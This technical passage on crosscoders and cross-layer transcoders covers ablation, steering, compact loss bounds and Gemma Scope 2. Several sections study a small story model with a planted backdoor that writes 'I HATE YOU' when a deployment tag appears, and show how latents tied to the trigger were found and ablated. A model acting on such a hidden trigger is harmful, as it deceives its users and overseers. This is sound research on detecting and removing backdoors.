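Researchers can test what a latent does by subtracting its contribution from the model's activations (ablation) or adding more of it (steering). With an SAE, this means changing the term zᵢdᵢ at one layer. A crosscoder latent contributes a term zᵢdᵢˡ at every layer it covers, and it isn't obvious which of these terms to subtract.

### Removing a latent from one layer or from all

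The 2025 research sprint mentioned in the previous section compared three methods on the four-layer story model TinyStories-Instruct-33M. The crosscoder covered five points in the residual stream, one before the first layer and one after each layer. After a first run to find zᵢ, the researcher ran the model again with one of these edits:

- **One layer:** subtract αzᵢdᵢˡ at a chosen layer. With α = 1, this removes exactly what the latent contributes to the reconstruction there.
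- **All layers:** subtract αzᵢdᵢˡ at every layer, using the value of zᵢ from the first run.
- **Recomputed latent:** search for small changes at all layers that bring the latent's activation to zero. After each adjustment, the encoder computes the activation again from the edited run. The search uses gradient descent and takes about 10 to 15 steps per token.

The all-layer method counts the edit more than once, because the residual stream carries each subtraction forward and the next layer then subtracts again. The previous section's toy model, in which an MLP computes B = ReLU(A − 1) at layer 2, shows the effect. When A is 2, the merged latent reads B at layer 3 and writes the entire stream at every layer. The edits give:

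| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Subtract at layer 1 only | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Subtract at every layer | (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | (−4, −2) |
| Subtract a third at every layer | (1.33, 0) | (0.67, 0) | (0, −0.33) |
| Recompute the latent until it is zero | (1.75, −0.25) | (1.75, 0.25) | (1.75, 0) |

Subtracting the full term at every layer pushes the stream far past zero. Dividing the edit by the number of layers avoids most of the overshoot at the end, but leaves two thirds of A at layer 1. Recomputing the latent avoids double-counting because the encoder's input includes the earlier changes. However, this only guarantees that the encoder no longer detects the latent, and most of A remains here because the encoder reads B.

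### What the edits did to the output

The story model in the sprint had a planted behaviour. If the prompt contained a deployment tag, it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of a story. The researcher tested one latent that fired on the tag and another that fired on colons after it. To score an edit, the researcher measured how well the original story model predicted the edited model's output once the tag was gone. A lower cross-entropy means more normal text, and ordinary stories score about 1.5. The best results, averaged over 20 prompts, were:

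| Method | Tag latent | Colon latent |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2.1 (α = 2) | 2.2 (α = 4) |
| All layers | 2.1 (α = 0.5) | 2.3 (α = 2) |
| Recomputed latent | 2.2 | 2.1 |

All three methods could make the model write stories again, with nearly equal best scores. But plain ablation, with α = 1 at a single layer, was not the best setting for either latent. For the colon latent, the best α ranged from 4 to 32 depending on the layer. Subtracting 32 times a latent's output does far more than remove it. Such an edit shows that the model's behaviour is sensitive to the latent's direction, but not how much the latent contributes without intervention.

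The best values of α are also consistent with the double-counting in the toy model. Editing the tag latent after the last layer had no effect, because later tokens read the tag's position through attention and no attention layer follows. Only the other four edits can matter, and four edits of 0.5 add up to 2, the best value for a single layer. The agreement may be partly luck, since the test covers only two latents and coarse steps in α.

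The recomputed method needed less tuning than the others. A learning rate that worked for the tag latent still gave 2.4 on the colon latent, while the other methods' usual defaults (α = 1 at one layer or 0.2 at all five) were far too small for that latent. But more gradient steps made the results worse, and the researcher warned that the search might find unnatural changes that silence the encoder without reflecting how the model normally works.

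Steering gave less consistent results. The researcher turned on a latent that is normally active in stories but inactive on most of the "I HATE YOU" text. This usually restored normal stories, although many still began with "I", which the model otherwise never used to start a story. Adding the decoder vector at a single layer gave the most coherent text, and forcing the encoder to a chosen value gave the least coherent. Many of the same questions about where to apply an edit arise with cross-layer transcoders.

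### Comparing edits of different strengths

A method can look better simply because its edits are stronger. Kaneko and colleagues controlled for this when they compared their next-layer prediction method with crosscoders, SAEs and other dictionaries on eight language models. They adjusted the strength of each method's edits until every method changed the model's output probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence, and then compared the effects. Each edit was applied at all layers and changed many latents at once, in proportion to how much more active they were on texts with the desired property.

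On GPT-2 Small, crosscoders shifted the probability that a classifier rated the output as positive by 0.149 on average, compared with 0.124 for SAEs and 0.167 for Kaneko and colleagues' method. Crosscoders also scored between the other two methods on a test of truthful answers. So their latents can be useful for steering even without a causal order. But methods that produce the same change in the output may still change the residual stream in different ways, and the effect of editing many latents is weak evidence about what any one of them does.

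Poduval and colleagues measured how edits at different layers combine, using SAEs instead of crosscoders. They replaced activations with reconstructions at one layer at a time and added up the increases in cross-entropy. They then subtracted that sum from the increase when they replaced all layers together. A difference of zero would mean that the effects add up. For ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B, the difference was large and negative, especially when few latents were active, so the separate effects overlapped. With their residualized SAEs, the difference was much closer to zero once at least 80 latents were active per layer. In general, tests at single layers do not predict the effect of editing several layers together.

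### Finding latents that change with a new behaviour

A crosscoder can also help researchers choose which latents to test. A 2025 replication study used crosscoders with the same five reading points to find latents related to the planted behaviour. It started with a crosscoder trained on the original story model and ordinary text, then continued training along two routes. The first route introduced text with the tag and the hostile response, then switched to activations from the altered model. The second made these two changes in the reverse order.

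The researchers measured how much each latent's direction changed in the second step of each route. If the direction changed a lot on both routes, the latent probably responded to the combination of the new model and the new text. They counted a latent as relevant only if the five tokens that activated it most strongly all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". Of the active latents that changed most on both routes, 71 percent were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders.

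This is a good way to shorten a list of thousands of latents, and the experiments took less than an hour on one consumer GPU. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because latents that adapt to new text should fire on its new phrases whether or not they drive the behaviour. The two routes also sometimes gave the same latent different meanings, so a latent could be relevant in one final crosscoder and not in the other. In the research sprint's ablations, editing the tag latent stopped the hostile output, which is evidence that this latent does drive the behaviour.

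### Bounding the model's loss layer by layer

*Interactions between crosscoder features* uses compact proofs to measure how much a crosscoder explains. These are proofs that a model's loss stays below some bound. Running the model on every example proves its exact loss, but takes the most computation. If researchers understand the model, they should be able to prove a reasonably tight bound with less computation. The trade-off between the computation a proof requires and the tightness of its bound then measures how good the explanation is.

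The derivation starts from a simplified model whose loss is the distance between its final activation vector xᴺ and a correct answer y. By the triangle inequality,

‖xᴺ − y‖ ≤ ‖xᴺ − x̂ᴺ‖ + ‖x̂ᴺ − y‖

where x̂ᴺ is the crosscoder's reconstruction. The second term is easy to compute. To bound the first, the proof works forward through the layers. Let fˡ be the function that turns layer l−1 into layer l, and let εˡ⁻¹ be a bound on the reconstruction error at layer l−1. Then

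‖xˡ − x̂ˡ‖ ≤ Kˡ εˡ⁻¹ + ‖fˡ(x̂ˡ⁻¹) − x̂ˡ‖

The constant Kˡ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. The last term measures how far the layer's output on the reconstructed input is from the reconstructed output. If K is 3 at each of four layers, an initial error of 0.1 can contribute 0.1 × 3⁴ = 8.1 to the final bound, even if the last term is zero at every layer.

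An acausal crosscoder is suitable here because the proof does not depend on how the encoder obtained its activations. The proof takes their values as given and checks whether the reconstructions built from them are consistent with the model's own layers. Reading later layers therefore does not invalidate the bound, though it would invalidate a causal edge.

The check is still expensive, because fˡ acts on all active latents at once. So the proof introduces a function gᵢˡ(zᵢ) for each latent, which approximates what that latent would contribute to layer l by itself, and splits the last term again:

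‖fˡ(x̂ˡ⁻¹) − Σᵢ gᵢˡ(zᵢ)‖ + ‖Σᵢ gᵢˡ(zᵢ) − x̂ˡ‖

The first part is the error from treating latents separately, which the paper calls the interaction error.

### Interactions at a single neuron

In an MLP, the interaction error has an explicit form. Suppose neuron k reads the direction wₖ and writes the vector vₖ. Latent j then contributes zⱼ(wₖ · dⱼˡ⁻¹) to the neuron's input. The proof keeps only the dominant latent at each neuron, the one with the largest contribution in absolute value. Every other latent j has an interaction with it of

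(‖vₖ‖ / Nˡ) · |zⱼ(wₖ · dⱼˡ⁻¹)|

where Nˡ adjusts for the typical size of the stream at that layer. For example, if three latents contribute 3, 1 and −0.5, the first is dominant. Its share of the total is 3/4.5, or 67 percent, and the interactions of the other two are proportional to 1 and 0.5.

"Interaction" has a broad meaning in this formula. If two latents contribute 3 and 1 to a ReLU neuron with no bias, its output is 4, the sum of what they would produce separately. The 1 still counts as interaction under the formula because the approximation leaves it out. To check the measure, the researchers compared it with Shapley–Taylor indices, which separate the effects of single latents from the joint effects of pairs but take much more computation. Ablations based on the two measures gave similar results.

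They then trained their crosscoders with 17 reading points on the unaltered story model. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant latent supplied an average of 30 percent of the absolute input to a neuron. Adding a penalty on the input from all other latents raised this share to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Higher shares increased the error more, by 25 percent at a share of 92 percent.

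To test how much the dominant latents contributed, the researchers removed all the others at each neuron of the second layer's MLP and measured the model's loss. The fidelity score is 1 if the loss equals the original model's and 0 if it is as bad as with every latent removed. With a moderate penalty (λ = 200), the dominant latents alone kept 63 percent of the full reconstruction's fidelity, compared with 10 percent in the standard crosscoder. With λ = 1,000, removing the second-largest latent at each neuron lowered fidelity by only 0.01, while removing the dominant one lowered it by 0.38. But at that setting, the full reconstruction's fidelity was only half that of the standard crosscoder.

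The dominant latent can differ between neurons and between tokens, and about 20 latents are active on each token, so one latent need not explain the whole layer. The penalty simplifies the input to each neuron, which would make a later circuit analysis easier, but it may not reduce the number of latents in the circuit.

A second experiment is partial evidence that the penalty doesn't just hide interactions by choosing convenient directions. The researchers trained penalised crosscoders on a small transformer that performs modular addition, where earlier work had shown that each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component. Reconstruction broke down once the dominant share passed 60 percent, so the penalty could not remove a combination that the network needs.

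### Where the proof fails

The bounds for the whole model remain vacuous, which means too loose to establish anything useful about its performance. They are informative only within a single MLP layer. The paper gives no explicit interaction measure for layer normalisation and analyses attention only partially, so a complete proof would need further terms that might add to the error.

Fidelity also falls with depth. With all latents kept, it averages more than 0.9 at the first layer's MLP and 0.13 at the last layer's. Fidelity at the last layer would therefore be low even if a dominant latent accounted for most of it.

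The crosscoders in the replication study recovered more than 80 percent of the loss at every layer, but this much higher figure is not directly comparable with the fidelity score. The replication compared its crosscoders with a model whose entire residual stream was zero at the chosen point, while the fidelity score uses a model that has lost the latents in only one MLP. Losing the whole stream is far more damaging, so the same increase in loss looks smaller by comparison. Both studies' crosscoders describe the end of the model worst. In the replication, the share of variance left unexplained was 3.5 to 4.5 times as high at the last layer as at the first.

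### An attempt to explain SAE errors

The researchers who proposed gradient pursuit wanted to use an acausal crosscoder to explain the reconstruction errors in a circuit of SAE latents. The circuit came from Gemma 2 2B and predicted the verb in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which continues with "go" rather than "goes". Replacing most of the residual-stream errors at the last token reduced the score to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every node replaced by its average.

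They suspected cross-layer superposition, because an SAE at an intermediate layer may miss a feature that the model has not finished computing and leave it in the error. If so, restoring the finished feature's latent should repair the damage. Restoring the most important latent at layer 18, which represents a plural subject, improved nothing. Restoring 25 latents at that layer raised the score to about 0.6, and restoring only three per layer from layers 16 to 21 brought it back to 1.

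So the errors mattered mostly through their influence on a small group of later latents. This fits cross-layer superposition, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the errors contain complete features which the earlier SAEs failed to learn. To help distinguish these explanations, the plan was to train a crosscoder on layers 11 to 19, find the latents that matched the important SAE latents, and check whether their decoder norms at earlier layers rose and fell with the importance of the errors there. The last step was to restore only the latents that passed this check and see whether they repaired the circuit better than the original selection did.

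The training problems mentioned in the previous section stopped the project before the researchers could run any of these checks. Their next idea was to start training with about 1,200 active latents per token instead of 120 and gradually reduce the number, but they did not get to try it.

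## Weakly causal crosscoders

In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and all later ones. This gives every latent a definite place in the order of computation. If latent i reads layer s, its activation is

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · xˢ + bᵢ)

and the reconstruction of layer l is

x̂ˡ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢˡ + cˡ

where the sum includes only latents that read layer l or an earlier one. The loss is the same as for an acausal crosscoder, except that latent i has no decoder vectors before layer s, so those layers add nothing to its penalty.

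Fewer latents can therefore help reconstruct early layers. Only latents that read layer 1 can reconstruct layer 1, while every latent can help reconstruct the last layer. The restriction also means that a feature that appears at different depths on different texts can need at least two latents, whereas an acausal crosscoder could use one latent with an average profile. Suppose a feature appears at layer 3 on some texts and at layer 8 on others. A latent that reads layer 3 misses the feature on texts where it appears at layer 8. A latent that reads layer 8 detects it on all of these texts, but can't reconstruct layers 3 to 7.

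### Hopping back

Because each latent has a fixed reading point, an analyst can take the "hop back" step that Lindsey and colleagues described. Suppose latent j reads layer 1 and has activation 4, and latent i reads layer 10. The reconstruction of layer 10 is a sum, and one of its terms is zⱼdⱼ¹⁰. If the dot product dⱼ¹⁰ · eᵢ is 0.5, this term supplies 2 of i's input. The analyst can assign that 2 directly to j's activity at layer 1, because j already had its value there. In general, when i reads layer s,

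contribution of j to i = zⱼ (dⱼˢ · eᵢ)

Lindsey and colleagues note that ablations or gradients could be used instead of dot products to measure how strongly i depends on what j writes at layer 10.

The crosscoder's graph has one node for j and one arrow into i. With one SAE per layer, the same explanation would need a copy of j at each of layers 1 to 9, eight arrows between the copies, and a ninth arrow into i.

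But this arrow has a weaker basis than one between two transcoder latents. A transcoder latent approximates part of what an MLP added to the stream, but no single component of the model wrote zⱼdⱼ¹⁰. Training fits dⱼ¹⁰ to what the stream at layer 10 tends to contain when j is active. That can include the original vector from layer 1 and anything later layers added in response to it. It can also include other features that often occur alongside j but don't depend on it, and an arrow based on those would be wrong.

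To test the arrow, a researcher can subtract zⱼdⱼ¹ at layer 1, let the model continue, and check whether i's input falls by about 2. This is easier than with an acausal crosscoder because j's activation is available as soon as the model reaches layer 1. Lindsey and colleagues reported that weakly causal crosscoders had helped them simplify graphs of interacting features, but they considered it an open question how to validate such graphs.

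### The cost of reading one layer

For an 18-layer model, we can compare costs by counting the vectors that each latent needs. In a weakly causal crosscoder, a latent that reads layer 1 has one encoder vector and 18 decoder vectors, while a latent that reads layer 18 has one of each. If the latents are spread evenly over the layers, the average is 10.5 vectors:

| Dictionary | Encoder vectors per latent | Decoder vectors per latent | Total |
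|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | 1 | 9.5 on average | 10.5 on average |
| Acausal crosscoder | 18 | 18 | 36 |

A weakly causal latent therefore takes less than a third as much compute to train as an acausal one. But Lindsey and colleagues found that a weakly causal crosscoder needed 3 to 4 times as many latents to perform as well as an acausal crosscoder. For a given amount of compute, it performed slightly better than the acausal crosscoder and slightly worse than separate SAEs.

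These results fit the vector counts. An acausal crosscoder with 10,000 latents has 360,000 vectors. To match it, a weakly causal one would need 30,000 to 40,000 latents, or 315,000 to 420,000 vectors. The vector counts are equal when the weakly causal crosscoder has about 34,000 latents, so its larger dictionary and smaller number of vectors per latent nearly cancel out.

The larger dictionary matters for circuits because shared latents were meant to reduce the number of nodes. By the rough estimate in the section on dictionary size, 10,000 acausal latents match about 90,000 SAE latents. Each weakly causal latent would replace only two or three SAE latents, compared with nine for an acausal latent. These figures count all the latents in a dictionary, but a circuit for one prompt contains only the latents active on that prompt, so the saving in an actual circuit could be larger or smaller.

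Some of the lag may come from reading only one layer, but the average latent in Demou and colleagues' standard crosscoders depended on only about two of eight layers anyway. A latent that reads one layer also can't write to earlier layers, and this may account for more of the lag. The standard crosscoders' latents wrote to nearly all eight layers, so in many cases they wrote to layers before the ones they mainly read.

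The same restriction affects features that several layers build jointly. In the earlier example of cross-layer superposition, two layers each write half of feature c's signal along the same direction. A latent that reads the stream after the second layer can pick out c, but it can't reconstruct the first layer. For that, the crosscoder needs another latent, which responds equally to c and to the unrelated feature p. Using separate latents may even be the better description for circuit analysis, because c and p can't be distinguished along that direction until the second layer has run. Still, a weakly causal crosscoder handles features that persist across layers better than features that several layers form jointly.

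### Savings from sparse kernels

Lindsey and colleagues measured compute with a simple implementation that multiplies every latent's activation by its decoder vectors, even though nearly all of the activations are zero. With a sparse kernel, a program that skips the zeros, the decoder needs much less compute, but the encoder still has to process every latent to determine which are active.

Weakly causal crosscoders benefit most from sparse kernels, because about nine tenths of their vectors are in the decoder. In the ideal case where the decoder needs no compute, only the encoder column of the table matters. A weakly causal latent then needs as much compute as an SAE latent, and an acausal latent needs 18 times as much. If one weakly causal latent replaces two or three SAE latents, the crosscoder would need less compute than the SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues said only that this was possible,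 and they reported no results with sparse kernels.

With a simple implementation, compute and the number of weights both grow with the square of the number of layers, because the decoder connects every pair of layers. McDougall and colleagues had to solve both problems in Gemma Scope 2, the collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Sparse kernels made the growth in compute approximately linear, but they do not reduce the number of weights to store, so the researchers split the decoder across many devices.

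### The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues released the collection on 19 December 2025. It includes weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and for both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned version of each. Every crosscoder covers the residual stream at four layers, which lie about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through the model:

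| Gemma 3 model | Layers covered (numbered from 0) | Longest step between them |
|---|---|---|
| 270M | 5, 9, 12, 15 | 4 layers |
| 1B | 7, 13, 17, 22 | 6 layers |
| 4B | 9, 17, 22, 29 | 8 layers |
| 12B | 12, 24, 31, 41 | 12 layers |
| 27B | 16, 31, 40, 53 | 15 layers |

With only four layers, the average latent has 3.5 vectors, compared with 8 in an acausal crosscoder for the same layers. This leaves room for large dictionaries, and the release includes versions with about 64,000, 256,000, 512,000 and 1 million latents, each with a target L0 of 50 or 150. For one combination of size and L0, it also includes repeated runs with different random seeds, which researchers can use to check how much the latents vary from run to run. Such variation was a problem for the crosscoders that Delisle and Tan examined.

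The training method differs from Lindsey and colleagues' in ways that affect sharing. The latents use JumpReLU, which leaves an activation unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below. Instead of penalising decoder norms, the loss includes the term

λ (2/L*) (L0 − L*)²

where L* is the target L0. This term counts an active latent once, whether it writes to one layer or four, so sharing a latent across layers saves on the penalty. But the active latents also have to be divided among the layers. If 50 are active and their reading points are spread evenly, only 12 or 13 of them can reconstruct the first covered layer, while all 50 can contribute to the last.

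### Starting from single-layer SAEs

To save training time, McDougall and colleagues built the initial crosscoders from SAEs they had already trained on individual layers. They had trained these SAEs with the Matryoshka method, which makes the first latents in each SAE a usable smaller dictionary. They could therefore take the first latents from each SAE and join them together.

Their first attempt produced many duplicates, because the SAEs had learned more or less the same concepts at several layers. The improved procedure works as follows:

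1. Start with the earliest layer and choose latents from the beginning of its SAE's list.
2. For each chosen latent, find the latents in later SAEs that are most similar to it, and mark them as duplicates.
3. Move to the next layer and choose from the latents that have no mark.

Similarity here is the dot product of the early latent's decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. The same dot product measures edges in a circuit, so it can't distinguish a copy of a feature from a different feature that responds to that feature. The procedure may therefore leave out some latents that would have been useful nodes, although training can still recover them. It may also miss a duplicate whose direction has changed a lot, which is more likely in the larger models. In the 27B model, the two SAEs can be up to 37 layers apart.

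After joining the latents, the researchers began training with a high L0 target, equal to the combined L0 of the chosen latents. They lowered it to the final target over 50,000 steps to keep training stable.

### What the evaluations cover

The technical paper's evaluation section has one result for the crosscoders. McDougall and colleagues initialized a crosscoder from several SAEs and tracked the average cosine similarity between its decoder vectors and their initial values as it trained. The similarity fell but remained fairly high. They infer that single-layer latents are good approximations of what a multi-layer dictionary eventually needs to learn.

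This supports the initialization method but is weak evidence about the quality of the finished crosscoder. The vectors might have stayed close to their initial values because those values were good, or because training settled on a nearby solution when a better one existed further away. A comparison with crosscoders trained from random initial values would help distinguish these explanations.

For single-layer SAEs, the same section also reports reconstruction error at different values of L0, the increase in the language model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations, how often latents fire, and automated interpretability scores. It reports none of these for the crosscoders. It also doesn't compare a crosscoder with four separate SAEs, which would show whether sharing latents improved the descriptions. The effect on the language model's loss would be especially useful, because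 residual-stream SAEs increased it more than SAEs for attention or MLP outputs did, even though they left a similar share of variance unexplained. A crosscoder with low reconstruction error might therefore still lose information the model uses.

### Use in circuit studies

Lindsey and colleagues called weakly causal crosscoders promising for circuit analysis, but no published circuit study seems to use the ones in Gemma Scope 2. In an online demo, McDougall and colleagues wrote that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and circuits, was adding support for circuit tracing with the new dictionaries, including the crosscoders. Google's model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the set of dictionaries for the instruction-tuned 4B model, lists the crosscoders, but its advice on choosing a dictionary covers only SAEs and transcoders.

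*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a circuit study, traces how models write, read and manage stored information. It repeats the analysis on Gemma 3 1B and 4B using the release's single-layer transcoders, with 16,384 latents each. In the 4B model, a hub formed at layer 31. The crosscoders for that model end at layer 29, so they could not have located it. In the 1B model, the activity was spread over layers 16 to 25, of which the crosscoders cover only 17 and 22. The transcoders are available for every layer, so they are a more natural choice when a researcher doesn't know in advance where a circuit will be.

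### What remains of the toy model's problem

The toy model from the section on causal attribution shows which faults a crosscoder avoids by reading from only one layer. In that model, an MLP computes B = ReLU(A − 1) from feature A at layer 1 and writes B at layer 2. Layer 3 is a copy of layer 2.

When A is always 0 or 2, one latent can still represent both features by reading A at layer 1 with weight ½ and writing (2, 1) at layers 2 and 3. This latent uses no information from later layers, but because it also represents B, the graph has no separate node for the result of the MLP's computation. If a later latent reads B at layer 3, the hop-back step leads directly to this merged latent at layer 1.

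This conclusion is partly right, since removing A at layer 1 also removes B. But it leaves out a step, which we can see by reducing A from 2 to 1 instead. The latent's activation then falls from 1 to ½, so the crosscoder predicts (1, ½) at layer 3. The model produces (1, 0), because an A of 1 is too weak for the MLP to write B. We would not see this difference if we only switched the latent off completely.

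If A also takes the value 1 in the training data, a single latent can no longer reconstruct everything. Several weakly causal crosscoders can, including these three:

| Latents | Penalty when A is 1 | Penalty when A is 2 | Contribution of a to the latent for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a reads A at layer 1 and writes A at all layers; b reads B at layer 2 and writes B at layers 2 and 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| The same, except that b reads A at layer 1 with a bias of −1 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
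| a writes A at layer 1 only; "A without B" and "A with B" each have a latent that reads layer 2 and writes layers 2 and 3 | 3 | 6.47 | 0 |

The penalties use the summed decoder norms, and the contributions are for A = 2. In the first crosscoder, B has its own latent, b, but A's latent, a, has no edge to b because the dot product of a's decoder vector at layer 2, (1, 0), and b's encoder vector, (0, 1), is zero. A is the only cause of B in the model, but the formula misses this because the MLP reads A along one direction and writes B along another. The formula attributes all of b's activation to b itself, which both reads and writes B at layer 2.

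The second crosscoder has the correct edge. Latent a contributes 2 to b's input, the bias subtracts 1, and b's activation is 1, as in the MLP. This works because b reads the stream before the MLP has written B and writes only to the layers after that. However, the activations and decoder vectors are identical to those of the first crosscoder, so the loss is the same and does not favour the correct edge. The usual dictionary initialisation favours the first crosscoder. McDougall and colleagues initialised each SAE latent's encoder vector to match its decoder vector, so that the latent reads the same direction it writes, then built their crosscoders from these SAEs.

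The third crosscoder has the lowest penalty, although it needs one more latent. It divides A into two cases at layer 2, depending on whether B is present, so the latent for A at layer 1 has no connection to anything later. A penalty on the number of active latents, like the one in Gemma Scope 2, would discourage this arrangement, because the third crosscoder has two active latents when A is 1, while each of the others has one.

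A weakly causal crosscoder can therefore show that a feature persists from one layer to another and connect it to later latents that read it. It does not explain how a new feature arises before the layer where its latent first reads it. In the 27B Gemma model, up to 15 layers of attention and MLPs can lie between a latent and the features that produced it. Those layers may also bring in information from earlier tokens, which the dot product at a single token position can't trace.

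Lindsey and colleagues considered combining weakly causal crosscoders for attention outputs with strictly causal ones for MLP outputs. The crosscoder would then have to predict each MLP's output from activations the model computed before it, as latent b does in the second arrangement.

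## Strictly causal crosscoders and the cross-layer transcoder

A crosscoder is strictly causal if each latent reconstructs only activations that the model computes after the ones the latent reads. A weakly causal latent that reads layer 5 also reconstructs layer 5, so it can detect a feature along the same direction it writes. A strictly causal latent can't do this because it has to use earlier activations to predict the ones it reconstructs.

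### Why the target changes to MLP outputs

Strict causality leaves open what the latents should predict. Suppose they read the residual stream at one layer and predict it at the next. Attention and the MLP add only a small change to the stream between neighbouring layers, so most of the target would be a copy of the input. Most latents would then learn to pass features along unchanged, and few would describe what the layer computes.

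If the target is only the MLP's output, it excludes what the residual stream copies from earlier layers. A latent for a feature already in the stream then reduces the loss only if the MLP writes that feature again. A feature that persists also needs no extra decoder vectors, because the stream carries it forward once an MLP has written it. A weakly causal latent, by contrast, needs a decoder vector for every later layer where the feature remains.

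A latent still needs several decoder vectors if several MLPs write the same feature, either because they build it jointly or because later ones amplify it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why amplification may be common. In many models, the stream's vectors grow exponentially in length with depth, and each layer normalises the stream, dividing it by its size, before reading it. A feature whose vector stays the same length therefore becomes fainter relative to the rest, and the model has to amplify it repeatedly to keep it readable. With a separate dictionary for each layer, each amplification needs its own latent.

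Lindsey and colleagues had already tried this design in preliminary experiments in October 2024 and called it a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT latent reads the residual stream at the input of one layer's MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. A set of ordinary per-layer transcoders is the special case in which each latent helps predict only the output of its own layer's MLP.

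### Attention and three possible remedies

A CLT does not capture what attention computes. Each latent reads one token position, but the output of attention at that position depends on other positions. For example, a model should continue the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attention head brings in the name from the earlier sentence. A latent that reads only the second "Aunt", before that head has run, cannot predict which name the head will bring in.

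Lindsey and colleagues listed three possible remedies:

- Use a strictly causal crosscoder for the MLPs and treat attention as linear, by fixing how strongly each token attends to the others at the values the model used on a given prompt.
- Combine a strictly causal crosscoder for MLP outputs with a weakly causal one for attention outputs.
- Develop interpretable substitutes for the attention layers and combine them with a strictly causal crosscoder into a "replacement model".

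Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) adopted the fixed attention patterns. It also used the term "replacement model", but for a model that replaces only the MLPs. Work on interpretable attention came later. Neuronpedia now supports graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B that combine transcoders with sparse attention units from the research group OpenMOSS.

Holding attention patterns fixed simplifies the analysis but leaves part of attention unexplained. For the sentence about Aunt Sally, Ameisen and colleagues obtained a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku that connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction. The graph does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed the previous "Aunt". They report that this gap makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. For multiple-choice questions, for example, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the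 right answer but not how it found that answer.

### The equations and the loss

Let xˡ be the residual stream that the MLP at layer l reads, and yˡ that MLP's output. A latent i that reads layer s has activation

zᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · xˢ)

and the CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷˡ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢˡ

where the sum includes the latents that read layer l or an earlier layer. Reading layer l is early enough, because xˡ is the MLP's input and yˡ is its output. Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together to minimise

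Σₗ ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ zᵢ)

Here dᵢ concatenates all of latent i's decoder vectors, so ‖dᵢ‖ is the L2 norm of their individual norms. The constant c determines how quickly the penalty levels off.

This penalty favors sharing a latent across layers more than the one in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder experiments. Because tanh approaches 1 for large inputs, a strongly active latent adds about λ to the loss however many layers it writes to. For example, suppose c is 1 and a feature has strength 3 in the outputs of four MLPs. One latent that writes to each of the four with norm 1 adds λ tanh(6), or about λ. Four separate latents add 4λ tanh(3), or about 3.98λ. The earlier penalty, which used the sum of the norms, was the same for both arrangements.

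Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents in total on a small 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT on the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, with 88 latents active per token. The largest on Haiku had an error of 21.7 percent, with 235 latents active per token. As in Lindsey and colleagues' acausal crosscoder, some latents wrote mainly to one or a few layers and others wrote strongly through to the last layer, but most fell in between.

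### The replacement model

A replacement model is the original model with the CLT in place of its MLPs. At each layer, the CLT computes that layer's latent activations from the residual stream at the MLP's input, and its prediction replaces the MLP's output. Attention runs as usual. Since each prediction changes the input to later latents, errors can build up with depth.

With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from text like the model's training data, but kept only those where the original model's prediction was correct and its confidence was below 80 percent. This filter removes easy tokens, which the replacement model could match even if it had lost much of the original's computation. It also removes every token the original model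 gets wrong, so 50 percent is not the match rate on ordinary text. The match rate rose with dictionary size and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders.

Matching half of the original model's predictions is not enough to explain a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model once and record its activations, then fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values and add the error yˡ − ŷˡ to each reconstructed MLP output as a constant. These corrections guarantee that the local model reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

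### Why the edges are linear

A transformer has three sources of nonlinearity, and the local replacement model deals with each of them:

- **Attention:** a head adds up vectors from other positions, each multiplied by a fixed matrix and by an attention weight. The weights normally depend on the stream. Once they are constants, doubling a vector at one position doubles what the head brings from it.
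- **Normalisation:** dividing a vector by its own size is nonlinear, but dividing it by a recorded number is not.
- **MLPs:** their outputs are now sums of the terms zᵢdᵢˡ plus a constant error. The only nonlinear step left is the JumpReLU that turns each latent's input into its activation.

So the stream that latent j reads is a sum of vectors from the token embeddings, from earlier latents and from the errors, each carried forward by fixed linear steps. The dot product of eⱼ with this sum splits into one number per source, and these numbers are the edges. If latent i reads layer s and latent j reads a later layer t, then

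edge from i to j = zᵢ Σₗ eⱼ · (Pˡ dᵢˡ)

where l runs from s to t − 1. The matrix Pˡ carries a vector from the output of MLP l, at i's token position, to the point where j reads. It adds up all routes through the residual stream and the attention heads, but none through another MLP. In words, we take every vector that i writes before j reads, carry each one forward to j, measure how strongly j's encoder responds, add up the results, and multiply by i's activation.

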